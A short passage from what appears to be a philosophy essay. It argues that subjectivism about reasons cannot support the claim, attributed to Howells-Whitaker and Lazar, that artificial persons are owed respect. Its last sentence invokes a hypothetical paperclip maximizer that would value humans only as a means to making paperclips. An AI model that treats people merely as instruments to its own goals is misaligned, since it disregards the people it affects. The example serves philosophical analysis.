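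Subjectivists about reasons can accept most of this, since many people care about fairness and so have a reason to act on it. But they can't accept Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's claim that, if artificial persons exist, we owe them respect whether or not we choose to give it. On a subjectivist view, someone who didn't care about fairness, and wouldn't after any amount of reflection, would have no reason to respect anyone except as a means to something else. Likewise, the maximizer would have no reason to respect us except as a means to making paperclips.
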